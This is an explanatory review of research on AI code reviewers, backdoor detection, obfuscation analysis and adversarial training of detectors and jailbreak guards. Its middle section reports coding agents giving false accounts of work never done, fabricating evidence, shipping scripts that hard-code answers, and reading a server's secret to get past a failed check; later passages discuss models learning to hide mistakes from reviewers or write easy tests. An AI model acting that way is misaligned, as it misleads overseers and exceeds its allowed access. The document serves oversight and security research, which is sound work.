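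In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied how much reasoning OpenAI's automated code reviewer, running on GPT-5.1-Codex, could do. They tested it on bugs from OpenAI's own code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs. A bigger budget mostly improved its calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy) and reduced false alarms.

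If that is right, a quick look produced most of the correct suspicions, and more reasoning helped the model discard the wrong ones. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The test set contained only known bugs, so if the model reported something new after longer reasoning, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was a discovery or a false alarm without human review. The published charts show only the hit rate. Because an earlier model had found every bug in the set, the test also leaves out the bugs that such models tend to overlook.

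The reviewer did worse on code that Codex had written than on human code, even though the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model. Its hit rate on Codex's code also fell faster as the budget shrank. Perhaps the model had already avoided the errors it finds easy to see, leaving mostly hard ones. Or the two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty, which is closer to what the researchers suggest. There is no sign here that having written the code helps a model find its bugs faster.

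A model glancing at obfuscated code would probably notice less than these results suggest. Trębacz and colleagues think review takes little effort because writing a correct change requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. That works when the reviewer can see what to check. In the readable price function, the line `shipping = 5` stands out immediately, and somebody who knows about the free-delivery offer can object to it. In a heavily obfuscated version, the reviewer might have to trace many steps before finding anything suspicious. OpenAI's reviewer also had explicit instructions to look for problems.

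### Running the code instead of reading it

A quicker way to find the hidden charge is to run the price function with a quantity of 0. It returns 5, and so does every correctly obfuscated version, however unreadable. A reviewer who can run the code can therefore observe an answer that would be hard to work out by reading.

Coding agents do this without any prompting. In August 2026, the security company Quarkslab described a couple of weeks of experiments in which Claude Code tried to recover hidden text from protected programs. The agent ran mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, and on Opus 5 in later sessions. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with debuggers, emulators (software that imitates another kind of processor) and programming tools. The programs were compiled for a different processor from the one in the agent's computer, so it couldn't just start them and read the output.

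The agent took almost the same approach every time. It located the encrypted data and the routines that used it, rewrote those routines in Python, and ran them. If a routine was too tangled to rewrite, it ran the original in an emulator. Quarkslab reported that the agent bypassed every protection, and never saw it undo one. The agent took about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code.

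Running the routines also avoids the problem that stopped the models tested by Morales and colleagues, which had to decrypt addresses without running any code.

Recovering one piece of text falls far short of understanding a program, but that text may be all a reviewer needs. Quarkslab doesn't think obfuscation has become pointless, because it still increased the resources the analysis needed. The company describes the work as exploratory and gives no overall success rate.

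Running code is limited because each run covers only one input. Suppose the price function adds another 50 to orders of more than 1,000 items. Three items at 10 each still cost 35, and an empty order still costs 5. The reviewer would have to try a very large order or read the code closely enough to see that it treats large orders differently.

A program may also behave differently when observed, or produce so much activity that the important part is hard to find. Check Point Research encountered the second problem with a malware family that hid its real control servers among many decoys. Sandbox runs produced network records that were usually incomplete and noisy. The researchers considered it more reliable to decrypt the program and read it function by function, and hoped generative AI would speed up that slow work.

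### Unreliable reports from agents

An agent that can run code may falsely claim to have run it. In one of Quarkslab's sessions, the researchers had accidentally left the list of hidden strings in the agent's workspace. The agent found the list, returned the right strings, and wrote a fluent description of a decryption it had never performed. In another experiment, the agent had to get an Android app's server to accept a request. After its attempts failed, it noticed the server was running on the same machine and read the secret from there.

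Some of the scripts the agent delivered were also misleading. It described one as an emulator, but the script only printed the answer. The session log showed that the agent had done real analysis by another method and then misdescribed it. Other scripts fell back on a fixed answer, which the agent had sometimes taken from a similar exercise. All of these scripts would pass a test that checks only the final answer, much as CodeRabbit got credit for blocking changes for the wrong reason.

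When an agent reviewing code says that it ran the code and found it safe, the claim needs a log showing that it ran the submitted code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the agent usually ran only its own corrected version.

Quarkslab's agents also raised false alarms. The company had added harmless code to check for debugging or tampering. Such code inspects files and permissions, and Quarkslab deliberately hid it. In several sessions, agents described the protected program as spyware or as malware that takes orders from a remote server. Once an agent had reached this conclusion, it interpreted later findings to fit and sometimes made up evidence. Its reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

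Misleading clues in a file can have the same effect as a bad briefing. One file name contained "sh2", the company's abbreviation for the second version of its string-hiding program. An agent took it for the name of a 1990s processor and looked for a way to decode that processor's instructions. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering tasks and found related weaknesses, including too much trust in what the agents observed and a tendency to stick to a plan.

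Running code therefore seems to help agents understand it more than it helps them judge whether it is malicious. The agent that mistook a protection for spyware had seen real file and permission checks but misunderstood their purpose. Quarkslab didn't measure a false-alarm rate, so these cases don't show how often such errors occur.

### A backdoor detector without a language model

Running the code can also replace a model's judgement. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool for detecting backdoors in open-source software without a language model. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives extra access to anyone who knows the secret trigger. Lily uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs.

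Lily watches system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It needs two versions of the software, one from before a change and one from after. Write s(x) for the set of system-call types that the new version uses on input x, and s₀(x) for the set that the old version uses on the same input. R is the collection of sets that the new version produces on a standard group of test inputs, which Lily keeps from earlier rounds of fuzzing. Lily flags an input if

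s(x) ∉ R and s(x) ≠ s₀(x)

The first condition is that the behaviour is unusual for the new version. A legitimate new feature that runs in the standard tests is already part of R, so it doesn't raise an alarm. The second condition is that the change introduced the behaviour, so Lily doesn't flag oddities that the old version already had. Kokkonis and colleagues found that requiring both conditions greatly reduced false alarms.

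For example, in 2011 attackers replaced the official release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, with a version that gave full remote control of the computer to anyone who logged in with a certain username. Ordinary logins didn't give that access, and neither did the clean version when given that username, so an input that triggered the backdoor would meet both conditions.

The researchers tested Lily on single changes (commits) and on complete releases from 13 open-source projects, with 20 ten-minute trials. The last column below applies Bayes' theorem to their averages, assuming that 1 item in 1,000 has a backdoor:

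| | Backdoored items | Safe items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 13 | 432 | 90% | 0.2% | about 31% |
| Releases | 50 | 50 | 83% | 4.3% | about 2% |

These rates on commits are far better than those of the detector in the first section, whose flags were right 0.6% of the time at the same proportion of bad items. Real backdoors are surely much rarer than 1 in 1,000 commits, so most alarms would still be false, but they would be quick to check. Even when two releases differed by thousands or millions of lines, Lily cut the code a person had to inspect to fewer than a dozen lines, which always included code that revealed the backdoor.

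The 90% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 13 backdoored commits, some of them synthetic. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, including the one on vsFTPd. They also examined five ways attackers might evade it, and judged that these take a lot of effort, may not work, and make the attacker more likely to be discovered.

Lily avoids much of the difficulty of reading obfuscated code because renaming a program's variables doesn't change its system calls. Most of the expert explanations that Guo, Song and colleagues studied depended on whether code fitted its software's purpose. Lily instead checks whether the software has behaved this way before, so it doesn't need to know the purpose. It therefore needs an earlier version to compare against, and it can't find a backdoor that was already there when monitoring began. It would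 also miss the extra 5 in the price function, since adding 5 to a total requires no system call.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer combines a language model with repository access, code execution and special training. Trębacz and colleagues developed it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the same model both writes and reviews code. Like CodeRabbit, it comments on pull requests. Most earlier systems saw only the changed lines and perhaps some of the code around them, which made reviews fast, but they could miss how a change affected the rest of the program.

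GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Dedicated training improved the results further. Human evaluators looked at reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects and found that the trained GPT-5-Codex made fewer wrong or unimportant comments. Untrained GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, found many important problems too, but also raised many false alarms.

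This is better evidence of improved discrimination than any result on hints, because the reviewer found more real problems and raised fewer false alarms. With access to the whole repository, a reviewer of the price function might find the page that promises free delivery. The published results don't separate the effect of repository access from that of running code.

Trębacz and colleagues tested instructions ranging from reporting only critical and certain bugs to reporting as much as possible. The broader instructions raised the hit rate but lowered precision, so a team can use the prompt to choose its reporting threshold. With repository access and a setup built for reviewing, GPT-5.1-Codex beat GPT-5 on both measures, although it is also a newer, specially trained model.

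OpenAI chose to favour precision, accepting a somewhat lower hit rate, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. The researchers want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) · cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) · cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a bug would take 100 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the chance that the comment is right, making it saves 100p − 10 − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 30 minutes on average, so it is worth making if p is above 25%. For a small flaw that would take only 15 minutes to deal with later, p has to be above 86%, so a reviewer should usually leave out doubtful remarks about style.

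Suppose the code might be stealing customer data, a harm equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes. By the same formula, a 0.3% chance of theft is enough to justify a comment. A reviewer that comments only when fairly sure is therefore convenient for ordinary bugs but badly suited to catching rare sabotage. OpenAI lets developers adjust how readily its reviewer comments through written instructions for a project or package. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz explains that parts of a code base differ in risk and in how much scrutiny they need.

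OpenAI also uses automatic checks while it trains models to write code. Unlike a deployed reviewer, these checks prioritize catching as many errors as possible, and false alarms matter less because no developer has to read them. The checks can also use extra information about what the task requires, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. OpenAI therefore trains the reviewer separately, and Trębacz says the training should not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code.

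The published figures from everyday use are as follows:

- As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and it reviews every pull request inside the company.
- It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself.
- Of its comments on those pull requests, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.
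- More than 80% of the reactions that people left on its comments were positive.

None of these figures measures the share of bugs the reviewer caught, because nobody knows how many it missed. The 46% figure doesn't measure precision either, because the code's author may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change to satisfy a wrong one. Even experienced engineers found it hard to grade comments on code that wasn't theirs. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour's work that it was right.

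The 7-point difference between Codex's code and human code could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging its own model's work, which would fit the results on reasoning budgets. It could also mean that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and see no sign so far that oversight is getting meaningfully weaker. They warn that developers may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

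Another danger is that the model learns to write code that its own reviewer doesn't object to. The researchers say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they track how often the reviewer raises problems that authors then fix. This would show if the reviewer's comments had become useless, but it might not show if the model had learned to hide its mistakes, because code with hidden mistakes and code that had really improved would both attract fewer comments.

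## Training models to notice what they can write

OpenAI's trained code reviewer made fewer wrong comments than an untrained model, but a reviewer can learn only from code whose faults somebody already knows. Collecting natural bugs is slow, and nobody can be sure they have found them all, but someone who alters a program on purpose knows what changed. For example, if a developer adds 5 to the total in the price function of a shop with free delivery, the original is a harmless example, the altered version is a harmful one, and the changed line is the correct diagnosis. A model that can obfuscate code or plant flaws in it could supply training data for a detector in the same way.

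These labels are sometimes wrong. A planted flaw may have no effect because another part of the program blocks it, and an edit meant to be harmless may do damage. The detector may also learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the harm, and then fail when someone alters code in a different way. The most informative tests therefore use alterations that were not in the training data.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

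An early version of this idea used people to plant the bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. The training had four main steps:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written so that it contained a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
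2. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. The contractor ranked three critiques by models alongside their own description.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to make CriticGPT write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

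A contractor who planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. On unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4, not people, graded that comparison.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than the contractors did, so CriticGPT's special training explains only part of its lead. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT.

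They also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made by accident. On these, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT caught more of these natural bugs and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so what it learned from planted bugs carried over to natural ones. However, the natural bugs were fairly easy, because a person had already caught each of them.

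The skill also seemed to extend beyond code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may have swayed some contractors.

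CriticGPT also invented problems. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this by generating many critiques of each piece of code and keeping the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's score + k · number of passages criticised

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a critique that covers two passages and 1.4 to one that covers five. The first ranks higher when k = 0, but k = 0.3 raises the scores to 2.6 and 2.9, putting the second ahead. Raising k favours critiques that flag more passages, much like lowering a detector's threshold.

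CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than the contractors did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer problems. These tests used only short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could also learn to plant the bugs, and later researchers tried this.

### A malware classifier retrained on rewritten scripts

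In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, Unit 42 used a language model to rewrite known malicious JavaScript so that it looked different, then discarded any version whose behaviour had changed. The remaining scripts were still malicious, so they kept their original label. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells the resulting detector.

To test the idea, Unit 42 rewrote phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier into 10,000 new versions and added them to its classifier's training data. The classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later then rose by 10%. The company trained the deployed version on tens of thousands of rewritten scripts.

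Splitting the samples by date makes this a better test than most. Real attackers wrote the later scripts, so the classifier was tested on changes the language model had not made. Unit 42 suggests that the extra training made the classifier less sensitive to superficial changes. That would fit the npm comparison, where a detector that relied on how malware tends to look became much less effective within two years.

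However, Unit 42 gives no false-alarm rate with this result, and a classifier trained on 10,000 more malicious examples may flag more scripts of every kind. It is also unclear whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points. A detection rate of 70% would rise to 77% if it is relative and to 80% if it is in percentage points. The experiment also doesn't show that training on a language model's rewrites improves detection more than training on an ordinary obfuscator's output would.

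The detector was also a separate deep-learning classifier, not the language model that rewrote the scripts. The result is evidence that a model's writing can help train a detector, but not that the model became better at detecting its own work.

### RankAlign and the two halves of one model

Other researchers have tried to make a single model's answers and verdicts agree without outside labels. Li and colleagues trained a model on pairs of replies that were already consistent. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard by seeking agreement on every candidate answer, including those the model would rarely give.

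For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B most often completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. To measure such conflicts, Rodriguez and colleagues give every answer two scores:

generator score = log(p / (1 − p))

validator score = log(P(yes) / P(no))

Here p is the probability that the model produces the answer (strictly, its first token), and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that it replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether the answer is right. The gap is small if the correlation between the two scores across all the answers is close to 1.

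RankAlign trains the validator to put answers in the same order as the generator does. It takes two answers, where w is the one the generator finds more likely and l is the other. With u for the logarithm of P(yes), the training minimises

loss = −log σ(u_w − u_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the validator outputs "yes" for w with probability 0.6 and for l with probability 0.8. This is the wrong order, and the loss is 0.85. If the probabilities were swapped, the loss would be 0.56.

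RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, which the abstract describes as closing the gap by 31.8%. On a task about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, Gemma's correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2, about three-quarters of the distance to 100.

The improvement carried over well to new words. When the training and test sets shared no words, the correlation still rose from 75.9 to 93.3. The improvement carried over less fully to differently worded prompts. Results on other tasks were mixed. After training on categories, Gemma's correlation rose by 13.4 points on synonyms but fell by 10.9 on predicting the last word of a passage. Training on trivia questions lowered its correlation on categories by 20.3 points.

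Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it a better judge. On the category task, the AUROC of Gemma's verdicts fell from 0.970 to 0.935, and on synonyms it rose only from 0.861 to 0.870. RankAlign uses the generator's preferences as the target, so the validator can learn the generator's mistakes. The training also made Gemma's answers worse on trivia, where the share of right answers among its hundred most likely candidates fell from 88.6% to 44.5%. The models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters and none of the tasks involved code, so these results are at most indirect evidence about obfuscation.

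### Verifiers that learn from test results

Running code on tests can provide the outside label that RankAlign lacks. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) used such labels to train verifiers, models that judge code without running it. Other models wrote solutions to programming problems, and the researchers ran every solution on the problem's tests. They gave the verifier lists of two to five solutions to the same problem, exactly one of which passed all the tests. The verifier reasoned in writing and picked one. It received a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 1 for an answer in the wrong format.

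Guessing would succeed 32.1% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. These are the percentages of right choices for verifiers of three sizes, all on problems that were absent from the training data:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions like those in training | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Solutions by stronger models | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Wrong solutions that almost work | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
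| Solutions altered to mislead the judge | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |

The alterations in the last row make right solutions look worse or wrong ones look better, and the verifiers had not trained on them. The largest verifier lost only about 4 points compared with the first row, but it needed long reasoning to do this. When the limit in training was about 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000, its score on the altered solutions fell from 73.2% to 58.1%. The smallest verifier scored 31.2% on them under the shorter limit, slightly worse than guessing.

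The wrong solutions in the third row pass at least 70% of their tests. Code with a deliberately hidden flaw would probably resemble them, because most of the program still has to work. Even the largest verifier chose wrongly in a third of these cases.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also varied how the verifiers learned. Those that trained only on their own correct verdicts scored about 12.6 points lower on average than those that also learned from their mistakes. Learning from a fixed set of verdicts instead of fresh attempts lowered the smallest verifier's score by 23 points but the largest verifier's by only about 7. On the nearly correct solutions, the largest verifier did as well with the fixed set as with fresh attempts, at about a fifth of the training cost.

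The verifier compares solutions side by side, with one known to be right, so its scores are not hit rates. It never has to decide whether a single file contains a problem, and it cannot raise a false alarm on a set of entirely sound programs. Comparing the scores with guessing also overstates what the training added, since the models could presumably judge some code beforehand.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

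A fixed collection of alterations eventually has little left to teach. In October 2026, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, reported on training attackers and defenders against each other, so that the examples get harder as the defenders improve. An attacker edits a real application to complete an ordinary programming task. In some cases it also has to introduce a weakness of a known type, and in others it must not. A defender then judges the change. The attacker's reward is

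reward = F · (1 − q)

F is 1 if the change works, passes the application's tests and matches its assigned label, and 0 otherwise. To check the label, the system tries to exploit the changed application in an isolated environment. The value q is higher when the current defenders judge the change correctly and confidently. If q is 0.8, a valid change earns 0.2 and an invalid one earns 0, even if it fools the defenders.

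Attackers also earn rewards when defenders wrongly flag a harmless change, so the defenders get difficult examples of both vulnerable and harmless changes. The defenders' reward weights the two equally, and the training holds their false-alarm rate to about 10%.

Running the code gave more reliable labels than inspecting it. In a sample of 600 changes, a tool that inspects code without running it flagged 18.3% of the unexploitable changes as vulnerable and missed 4.6% of the exploitable ones. But when the researchers reviewed by hand 60 changes that had been labeled harmless by running the code, they found 2 that arguably weakened security.

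The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model. The following table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%:

| Defender | Application used in training | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised training on fixed security data | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one defender together | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four attackers and four defenders together | 87.0% | 64.8% |
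| Claude Opus 4.8, with written notes from earlier rounds | 71.2% | 60.4% |

The final defender in the fourth row is a single model, because the others serve only to train it. It gained 25.6 points on the application it trained on but only 8.9 on the unseen ones, so about a third of the improvement carried over. The unseen applications used programming languages that were not in the training, but their weaknesses were of types the defender had already trained on, so the result does not show that it can detect a new type.

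The defender was also tested on vulnerable changes written by an attacker from a separate training run, and it scored 62.3%. It therefore works to some extent against an attacker it wasn't trained against. This figure can't be compared with the 59.3% for supervised training, which was measured on a different set of changes.

Part of the defender's success may come from superficial clues. A simple classifier using features such as the size of a change and the number of checks it added or removed scored 57.9% on the unseen applications. But the defender did much better than the classifier on a stricter measure, correctly judging both the vulnerable change and its harmless counterpart in 41.0% of pairs, compared with the classifier's 11.8%.

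At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the defender caught 53.0% of the vulnerable changes in the unseen applications, and the supervised version caught 42.4%. If 1 change in 1,000 were vulnerable, about 0.5% of the defender's flags would be correct. Of 30 real, publicly reported vulnerabilities, the defender caught 19 and the supervised version caught 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

Training against an adapting opponent seemed to help. The defender reached 64.8% on the unseen applications, but only 60.8% when the attacker stopped learning. Four models without joint training reached 62.2%, so some of the gain may come from using several models. Joint training also needed a supervised stage on labelled examples first. Without it, the defender reached only 54.2%, slightly worse than with no training, partly because the attackers then rarely produced valid changes.

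When the researchers made the training more varied by adding six applications and five types of weakness, the score on the unseen applications rose further, to 67.6%. Most of the gain was in detecting missing permission checks, where the score rose from 61.7% to 69.0%.

Pahwa and colleagues used the same method to train a guard model against jailbreaks. Without a guard, 36.0% of the requests in a standard test got a harmful answer. A guard with only supervised training lowered this to 9.2%, and the jointly trained one lowered it to 4.6%. The system refused 3.5% of a separate set of safe requests with the supervised guard and 3.8% with the jointly trained one, so extra refusals do not seem to explain the gain.

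### Sharing one model between the roles

If practice in writing improves noticing, a model trained to do both should be better at noticing. The joint training by Pahwa and colleagues does not test this. Their attackers and defenders share a base model that stays fixed during training, and each trains its own small set of additional weights. A defender can therefore learn from an attacker's new skills only through the examples the attacker writes.

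Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained one model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). The model rewrites requests as the attacker and then answers them as the defender, and training in both roles updates the same weights. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

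Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe if this contest reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a safe refusal scores 0 for the defender and a harmful answer scores less than 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any request still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to that request and push the average below 0, which is a contradiction. The guarantee depends on the reward model judging harm correctly, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. The proof also works for two separate models, so it isn't a reason to use one model for both roles.

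The researchers compared this self-play with training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with extra training in both cases to preserve its general conversation skills:

| | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered harmful requests answered, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Altered harmful requests answered, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
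| Altered harmful requests answered, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Altered harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play produced the safer model on all three sets of harmful requests, but that model also refused slightly more harmless ones. WildJailbreak is the least independent test because the training requests came from the same collection. Liu and colleagues also tried three automated attack methods that were not used in training. Training lowered the success rate of one from 21.8% to 10.8% and of another from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

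The defender learned to answer safely, which is different from learning to report that a request is disguised. Self-play also differs from defender-only training in several ways that could each explain the improvement. The attacks adapt to the defender, and the model trains on about 50% more examples and also learns to attack.

Training one model both to write programs and to write tests that find bugs in them can also backfire. If the model can see its own program, it can write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them, which offsets the penalty for weak tests. To avoid this, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained two separate models with opposing rewards. On benchmarks for writing code, these beat a single model in both roles at all three sizes tested. But the separate tester could see the program it was testing, while the single model could not, because the researchers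 wanted to prevent cheating. The result may therefore reflect the tester's better access rather than the separation itself.

### Practice in writing or practice in detecting

Practice on labelled examples is the best-supported explanation for the gains in detection. CriticGPT trained on bugs that people had inserted, and Unit 42's classifier doesn't write code. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their verifiers on other models' solutions, and Pahwa and colleagues never trained their defenders as attackers. All these detectors apparently improved without practising the alterations themselves. Writing ability still mattered in some of these projects for producing the examples, and a writer that adapts to the detector seems to produce better ones.

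However, not all of the detectors learned a general skill. ChatDEOB, the model trained to clean up obfuscated code, did much worse on code that combined several transformations. The defenders trained by Pahwa and colleagues kept only about a third of their gain when tested on new applications. The largest verifier in the *Aletheia* experiments generalized better, but its task was to choose between solutions, not to search a file for hidden harm.

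Learning to write obfuscated code may also help a model notice it. Self-play is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of learning to write. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on writing only, detecting only, or both, with the same number of examples, and then test each copy on unfamiliar alterations mixed with harmless code. If the writing-only copy caught more alterations without raising more false alarms, that would show that practice in writing improves detection.
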